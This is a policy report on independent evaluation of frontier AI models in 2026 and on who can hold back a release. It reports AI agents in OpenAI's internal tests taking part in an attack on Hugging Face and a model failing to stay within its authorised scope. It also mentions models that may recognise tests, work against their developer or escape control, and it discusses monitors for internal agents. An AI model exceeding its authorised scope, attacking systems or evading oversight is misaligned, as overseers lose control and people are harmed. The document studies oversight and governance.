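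Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi welcomes the programme but objects that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

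Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams and that it sets different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the METR agreement is easy to confirm because OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

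OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking its safety claims.

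The critics are right about the pledge. An employee doing similar work would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague, and would be able to read the company's messages. OpenAI's point about standards is partly fair, because no authority has set any. But the forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had already agreed to broader terms with one of the same evaluators. OpenAI could still extend the pilots into something closer to what Altman promised. For now, they mainly cover training and internal use, so they do not guarantee that a review will be finished before OpenAI's next public release.

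### The dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was negotiating these agreements, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, asking OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and warning that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

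Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says a manager told him orally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was that he had raised safety concerns. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

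OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. They say the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covers and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also say that they agree with the letter about keeping AI models easy to monitor, and that contracts with outside assessors were coming. OpenAI signed those contracts the following month.

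Nobody outside the company can settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published its investigation or described the breach. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for leaking secrets and may have privacy reasons for saying little about it. The three researchers may not know everything the investigators found.

The dispute could still make later reviews harder. An employee deciding whether to tell Apollo about a failed test may not know whether OpenAI would treat this as cooperation or as mishandling information. Written rules about what staff may tell reviewers would help, as would a promise not to punish anyone who follows them in good faith. OpenAI's approved list gives some staff clear permission, but it may make everyone else more cautious.

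### Few reviewers, and who funds them

Good terms are of limited use if a review has too few people. In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI. If they all work full time, that comes to about 104 person-weeks, roughly 35 times as much as the METR assessment.

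Even so, six people can't examine everything at a large developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that METR's team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He still prefers six evaluators to none, and suggests judging Anthropic by whether it adds more as its models improve.

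Reviewers can use AI to do some of the reading, but its analysis can be unreliable. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so many records that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones. The investigators also could not query the model involved. OpenAI could have fixed that by granting more access, but the investigators needed more people or more time to handle the volume of records.

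METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, so it loses no fee if it publishes an unwelcome report. But companies have given it access to models and free use of them, including for its own research and engineering, and a company could respond to such a report by inviting another evaluator next time.

The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, according to thezvi, who thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer. But a company that mainly helps a developer's own researchers has a different job from an independent reviewer, so the public should not count its work as independent review.

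Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, all large developers could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign reviewers and pay them from it. A company could then no longer punish a reviewer by withholding the next contract, although the reviewer would still need the company's cooperation to get access.

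### Laws that create auditors

Lawmakers have begun to take some of these choices away from companies. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a state register for AI auditors. A register can show the public who does this work, but does not by itself give auditors access to a company. Brundage and colleagues want a stronger body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies.

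Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit of their compliance with the law every year, but each developer hires the third party that audits it. The law also requires developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and the audit covers this requirement.

An annual audit does not have to come before any particular release. If an auditor finishes on 1 March and the developer releases a new model on 10 March, customers could use that model for almost a year before the next audit ends. Even then, the auditor would be checking whether the company complied with the law, not what the model can do. If the company's framework never promised outside testing, the company might pass without any outsider having tested its newest model.

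Regular audits have an advantage over reviews tied to a launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of following public releases. This let METR examine the risk from agents that companies used internally, including whether those agents could start running without human knowledge or permission.

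## Who can hold back a release

A reviewer who finds a serious danger in a model can seldom stop its release. Someone with authority over the model has to act on the finding, and that authority takes four forms:

- Advising means telling the people in charge what a model can do, or what they should do about it. They can ignore the advice.
- Requesting means asking a developer to delay or restrict a release that it has a legal right to make.
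- Blocking means forbidding a release before it happens.
- Withdrawing means ending access that has already begun.

| Who | Powers in 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio | Advise | They need the developer's consent for early access |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | Advise | It also needs the developer's consent |
| Developers | Block or withdraw their own models | They cannot recall published weights |
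| The US government | Advise, request, and withdraw through export controls | No federal law makes a release depend on its approval |
| The European Commission | Restrict or withdraw a model, since 2 August | Developers need no approval before release |

A company may find it hard to refuse a request from a government that can punish it. American developers faced this problem in June 2026.

### How developers decide

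Developers have the broadest power to hold back a release because a model stays private until they release it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test whether a model reaches the High or Critical capability threshold, then document its safeguards and the evidence that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews this material and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

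Outside evaluators may supply some of the evidence, but they cannot block a release. If SecureBio thought a model needed another month of tests, it could tell OpenAI so, and OpenAI could release the model anyway.

A company can also rewrite its framework. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developers would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models.

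Close competition is a major reason for releasing a model too early, so Anthropic's promise now lapses when it would matter most, though Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say publicly that it has done so.

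Developers have held models back without a legal order, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By mid-November, customers were using a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a new version.

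The GPT-6.1 decision shows that internal tests can stop a launch even when a company has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a company's leaders disagreed with their testers, because OpenAI accepted the results.

### Board committees under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models. They agreed to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee check their compliance. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

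CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports deadlines the White House announced after a 3 December meeting. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for these controls and will "aim to have" an independent board committee meet. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that the controls will cover cybersecurity and biology, and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum.

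A board can already stop a release, since it can overrule the chief executive. The new committees could make that more likely by giving directors regular safety information from someone other than the managers who want to launch. But the White House described the committees' job as reviewing compliance with the accord, and a committee could do that fully without considering whether to release a particular model. The timing is also awkward for the auditors, because companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

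### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the release of frontier models.

Under section 3(a), several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

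Section 3(b) told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The government must protect the developer's confidential information.

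Section 3(c) rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

The order places the review before a limited preview, although some press accounts describe the framework as a review before public release. A developer that followed the order could not give a model to 50 partners for months before showing it to the government. In this respect, the order is better designed than a rule tied to general availability.

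The order is weaker in other respects. It limits access to thirty days at most and sets no minimum. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not by itself make a model qualify. The order also doesn't explain what should happen if the government finds a serious danger. Officials can advise the developer to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to require it.

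### Two interventions in June

The government soon did more than advise. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Advising, under a voluntary framework that does not yet exist |
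| 12 June | Commerce imposes export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawing |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners | Requesting |
| End of June | Commerce rescinds the export controls | – |
| 8 July | News outlets report that Commerce has cleared GPT-5.6 | Requesting, with the request now lifted |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | – |

Commerce's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a withdrawal, since Anthropic had already launched them. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the decision, and that the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech sued. Commerce fully rescinded the controls at the end of June but said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government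 Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

Lawyers had foreseen that the government might use export controls in this way. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) listed them among the most promising existing powers for overseeing frontier AI, along with the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers. They also concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The Fable 5 case is consistent with both judgements. Two models went offline within hours under an existing power, but customers had no published standard from which to predict the shutdown or its end.

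OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable, on 26 June. It had told the government beforehand about its plans and the models' capabilities. According to The Telegraph India, OpenAI wrote that it was limiting the first release "at their request". The company objected to making such limits a long-term norm because they kept useful tools from customers and from partners abroad.

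OpenAI's own framework would have allowed a wider launch, because the company had concluded that Sol was below the Critical level in cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not combine them into a complete attack without human help. OpenAI gave as one reason for a phased release that benchmarks cannot cover every way of using a model, so it might have chosen a gradual launch anyway.

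The government approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. Commerce agreed to a broad release, and OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days after the preview began.

Ordinary customers had no gap between release and review for whatever capabilities CAISI had finished testing. If its tests ended on about 8 July, the preview partners had access about 12 days before then. The executive order sets a different sequence, in which the government gets access before any partner.

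A release check also does not address how a company uses the model internally. Within days of GPT-5.6 Sol's public release, agents running the model in OpenAI's internal tests took part in the Hugging Face attack. Commerce had just cleared the public product, but the attack does not show that its decision was wrong, because that product had different safeguards.

### Was it really a request?

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to limit GPT-5.6. The executive order was voluntary, and the agencies had not yet finished the framework. But when OpenAI agreed to limit the model, its competitor's best models were still offline under a government order. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

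The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, and contrasts them with the order's promise of no mandatory licensing. Later remarks by Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, support this reading. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

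The comparison with licensing fairly describes the pressure on companies, but a proper licensing system would tell applicants what they had to prove and how to appeal, and OpenAI had no assurance of either. The evidence is also too limited to establish that every developer now needs the government's permission, since it comes from two cases within one month and Commerce lifted both restrictions fairly quickly.

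### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Officials planned to brief selected companies on 4 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, and it expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

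In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and it appears not to have been published since.

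Secrecy about the test questions makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly and so avoid designation. That reason does not apply to the length of the review, the possible outcomes or the right to challenge a decision. De Mooy points out that the government has long published technical thresholds for export controls, such as encryption key length, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

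De Mooy also mentions that CAISI was reportedly told, soon after Trump signed the order, to stop publishing its model assessments. The instruction, if there was one, cannot have covered every model, because CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July. If it covered American models, the government could finish a review in time and customers would still learn nothing from it.

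### European duties and powers

The European Union's powers come from its AI Act, which imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total calculation. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that they will reach it, so the Commission can know about a model while it is still being trained.

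The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to give developers a way to meet their duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Under the safety and security chapter, signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Two further duties bear directly on independent review:

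| Duty | What the developer must do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Model report | Give the Commission's AI Office a report by the time the model enters the EU market, including the reasons for going ahead and any reports from external evaluators | The full report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and promptly receives an interim report |
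| External evaluation | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests | The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or the developer searched early and could not appoint a qualified evaluator |

The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

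These duties come closer to requiring independent review before release than any American law does. A developer must complete an assessment that includes external tests before putting the model on the market. But the developer initially decides whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to skip those tests. The AI Office may also not receive the model report until release day, or the full report until three weeks later, which leaves it no time to object before release.

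Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If a developer refuses such a demand, which the Act calls a "request", the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

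The Commission can therefore withdraw a model from the EU market, but developers do not need its approval to launch one. If officials first see the evidence on release day, they will probably act after customers have the model. Late action could still protect users of a hosted service, but it would do much less once a model's weights were public.

### The case for a legal power to block

In the United States, officials already have ways to stop a release, but no law explains when they should. Supporters of a dedicated legal power argue roughly as follows:

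1. Some models could cause harm that nobody can reverse or compensate for after release.
2. A developer may release such a model anyway, because it earns the revenue but bears only part of the harm.
3. Reviewers can prevent that harm only if someone acts on their findings when the developer will not.
4. A government can bind all the competitors in its market, whereas a company can bind only itself.
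5. The law should therefore let a public authority block a release under stated conditions.

Anthropic defended the claim about harm in June, when it published a proposal for federal legislation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company argued transparency alone was no longer enough and pointed to Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. That example shows a dangerous capability, but not how often criminals would get past a product's safeguards.

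Developers sometimes give up revenue for safety, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But Anthropic has also announced that it may not pause alone if competitors are close behind. A law that applied to those competitors would remove much of Anthropic's reason for continuing, which may help explain why it later asked for regulation after weakening its own promise.

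Few findings by outside reviewers have led to binding action. The Belfer Center found such action in only one of 211 adverse cases, though private fixes may have made it unnecessary in others.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on how well the authority judges models. Officials would have to catch at least some dangerous models that a company wanted to release, without blocking so many safe ones that the losses outweighed the benefit. CAISI has tested unreleased models, so it is better prepared than an agency that has not. But it still relies on tests that models may recognise as tests, and on developers for much of the evidence.

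### Discretion and free speech

Much of the opposition concerns how officials would use the power. Cato argues that the executive can already penalise an AI company without publishing its reasons, meeting a threshold or offering an appeal. Anthropic's experience shows why companies might worry. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February. Four months later, the administration took Anthropic's best models off the market. The two decisions may be unrelated, but outsiders cannot tell without a public explanation.

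De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release, and proposes rules to limit their discretion:

- The government publishes the kinds of capability that lead to a review, even if the tests stay secret.
- Each review has a maximum length, and the developer may release the model when time runs out.
- To restrict the model for longer, officials must identify a legal power and explain why they are using it.
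- Every decision comes with written reasons and a route to appeal.

These rules would answer much of the objection. A new law with these rules would also look safer than the present arrangement, since officials already have the discretion that critics fear. But with automatic release at the deadline, an understaffed agency could run out of time to review the most complicated models, which may also be the most dangerous.

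Cato also raises a free speech concern. People use AI models to write, argue and find information, and the company that builds a model makes choices about its output. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much of this activity. Cato warns that a president could declare a model dangerous when the real complaint was that it seemed "too woke" or spread misinformation.

Lawmakers can reduce the danger by defining the harm narrowly. If a power applies only to mass deaths or enormous physical damage, officials have little excuse to use it over the political content of a model's answers, and a court can check whether the evidence fits the definition. A narrow definition works less well for open weights, because the government would be stopping a publication in advance, and American courts are particularly suspicious of such orders. A law covering open weights would probably need a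 stronger justification, even though late action achieves least for them.

### Incumbents and foreign rivals

A power to block could help the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and evaluators and already know the officials involved. For example, the companies that officials invited to briefings on the August framework could prepare for the rules, while smaller competitors could not. De Mooy raises a similar concern about customers. By August, about 100 organisations had early access to models under the government's arrangements, and nobody had published how they qualified.

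Publishing the rules would remove one unfair advantage. Lawmakers can also set thresholds that exempt small companies. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). But a small company could build a dangerous model, perhaps by modifying someone else's, and a computing threshold may miss improvements that need little computation.

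Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. An American order would not stop a Chinese company such as Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing weights that anyone could download. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 implied an American lead of about four months in cyber capabilities. If that lead is typical, a 45-day delay would use up more than a third of it.

That calculation usually overstates the loss. An order against one model would not stop other American companies, and the developer might be able to continue its research while customers waited. Governments can also apply the same rules to foreign companies that sell in their market, as the EU does. Still, if others are about to publish the same capability, a domestic block can only delay its spread. The value of the block then depends on whether defenders use the delay to fix their systems.

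### The FRONTIER Act

Two American proposals turn these arguments into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. It covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and divides their developers by size:

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
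|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | A transparency report by release day, and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety framework and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that at the two upper levels, an auditor checks whether a large developer follows its chosen framework, while a verifier also judges whether a very large developer's safety practices are adequate.

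If a verifier decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger were too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

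The company can ask for a quick administrative hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. It can later go to federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds.

Because the power covers internal use, the secretary could in principle have suspended the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the harm from that attack was far below the bill's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The secretary would have needed evidence that much worse harm could follow.

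The bill's definition of "imminent" may be broader than it sounds. It means "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk could be imminent even if the disaster is not. For example, if a model could help terrorists make a weapon but they would need a year to do it, the risk arguably exists today. A court might prefer a narrower reading, and lawmakers could settle the matter by defining the word more clearly.

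The process for less urgent problems is slower. If a verifier learns that an earlier assessment no longer holds, it sends the developer a supplemental report. The developer has seven days to describe its response, the verifier has another seven to judge it, and the government receives both documents within 21 days of the report. Customers can use the model throughout. Like SB 53, the bill lets developers publish their transparency reports on release day. It also does not require a newly finished assessment for each release.

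Any frontier developer could receive an emergency order, but only very large ones must have a licensed verifier. The secretary would have to learn of a danger at a smaller company from an incident report, a government test or someone inside the company.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft, as Politico first reported on 16 October. CNA's account of that report allows a comparison between the draft and the House bill.

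| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Source of the harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, or escape from control |
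| Start of the 72 hours | The verifier decides that the risk is imminent | The evaluator completes its assessment |
| Who issues the order | The secretary of commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Other federal agencies | Cannot restrict a model on these grounds | Cannot suspend a model at all |
| State laws | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks | Overrides certain state laws |

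Suppose an evaluator discovers an imminent danger on day 5 of a 30-day assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would learn of it by day 8. Under Anthropic's draft, if Politico described it accurately, the evaluator could wait until day 33 to report it. A responsible evaluator would probably report sooner, but lawmakers could easily remove the difference by counting the deadline from the discovery.

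A judge would offer more protection against political misuse than the secretary, because the government would have to present evidence before it could stop a model. The secretary could act faster. Judges can also issue urgent orders, but they would have to understand unfamiliar technical evidence quickly. One compromise would let the secretary impose a very short suspension and require a judge's approval to extend it.

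An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft reflects the company's June proposal. That proposal also named a fourth danger, AI that speeds up AI development, which is not among the reported grounds for an order. Anthropic has an interest in this omission because its own models do a growing share of its research.

Charlie Bullock, a co-author of the 2024 study of existing powers, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had, but he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's ban on action by other agencies would probably protect Anthropic from a repeat of the June suspension unless Commerce persuaded a judge. The ban also answers the complaint about unexplained executive decisions.

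### Where the bills stand

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no further action up to September. That month, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

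The November elections changed those plans by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

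No lawmaker appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft. The news service Newsquawk relays a claim by unnamed sources that three senators were close to proposing a separate bill when disagreements with Anthropic delayed it. The company reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders. The claim is unconfirmed, but it concerns the question on which Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ most.

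Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to suspend or shut down its AI only after a serious incident. Such an order could limit the damage from a bad release, but the secretary could not use it to make a developer wait for a review.

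## How long a review takes and what waiting costs

Outside evaluators have had from three days to several months to review frontier models. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Recorded review periods for 2026 vary widely. The last two rows of the table are plans that evaluators and OpenAI agreed on in November.

| Review | Time | What it covered |
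|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research on GPT-6 Astra | 3 days | Deception and sabotage |
| SecureBio on GPT-6 Astra | 4 business days | Biology, with a reduced scope |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack | 6 days | The agents' behaviour, but not OpenAI's response |
| CAISI on GPT-5.6 | Up to about 12 days during the preview | Further tests before general release |
| METR at Anthropic | 3 weeks, one person | Part of the monitoring of internal agents |
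| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | 3 weeks, two people | The monitoring of OpenAI's own agents |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months, six people | Four claims about models working against their developer |

Apollo and SecureBio had the least time when they were working towards a launch. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days, according to the AEF-1 standard, and both had far less. No launch depended on the three-week reviews, which examined how companies monitor their agents.

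Reviewers can save time by preparing tests before a model exists. The UK's AI Security Institute took months to build its Zero Energy network, but a model could then complete the test in hours. Other work, such as attacking a model's safeguards or finding out whether it recognised a test, has to wait for the model.

### How 90 days became 30

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked draft of Executive Order 14409, under which developers could voluntarily give the government a model up to 90 days before wider release. According to CyberScoop, the draft would also have helped cybersecurity testers in critical industries get access.

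Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that he worried that American companies would lose their lead over China. AI companies and David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, had warned that 90 days was too burdensome, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

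Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing reporting by Semafor, says that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called Trump to oppose the draft, while OpenAI broadly supported it. National security officials had wanted the 90 days. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

On 2 June, Trump signed the order with a 30-day limit after concluding that enough of the industry would accept it. The limit was therefore a political compromise, not an estimate of how long the tests take. Thirty days is about 21 business days, just over the AEF-1 figure. A 14-day limit would have given reviewers only 10 business days.

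Ordinary customers may wait longer than 30 days, because public release usually follows the preview for trusted partners, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

### Thirty days and a seven-week lead

Companies resist even a short wait because a model doesn't stay ahead for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the median model to lead that index has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

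| Window | Business days | Share of a 49-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | 29% |
| 30 days | About 21 | 61% |
| 90 days | About 64 | 184% |

If a developer finishes a new leading model and waits 30 days to release it while its rivals do not wait, it would typically have 19 days of its 49-day lead left. If it waits 90 days, a rival would typically have overtaken it 41 days before its customers could use the model.

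A company loses much less by waiting if its rivals wait too. If one company finishes a model on day 0, another finishes a better one on day 49, and both wait 30 days, they release on days 30 and 79. The first company still leads for 49 days. This helps explain why companies care so much about whether a rule covers all their competitors, including Chinese ones.

A review can also delay release by less time than it takes, because reviewers can work while the developer is still preparing its product, provided someone checks any later changes. In the first section's worked timeline, a 28-day review postponed general availability by only eight days because the reviewers received the model early.

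### Time to build and time to check

A fixed window ends on its last day whether or not the reviewers have finished. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose tying the next step to finished work instead. They want each developer to publish two durations, which they call clocks, for every new generation of its models:

- Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release.
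- Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review that it defined before starting. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained.

Rosenbacke and colleagues chose "time to check" over "time to understand" because a review with a defined scope has an end, while understanding a model may not.

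Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on review debt, which builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed important uncertainties, incidents and changes in the previous one. They reject the idea that there is a natural limit at which people lose control because checking takes longer than building. They see no reason why an adequate review must be quicker than training, and they point out that the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

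Suppose a developer finishes a new version every six weeks, and a team needs eight weeks to review each one. Forty-eight weeks after the first version, the team finishes its sixth review and the developer finishes its ninth version. A second team would clear this backlog, since each team would receive a version every 12 weeks. But the findings on each version would still arrive two weeks after the next version was ready. Whether those two weeks matter depends on what the findings are and whether the developer needed them for its next decision.

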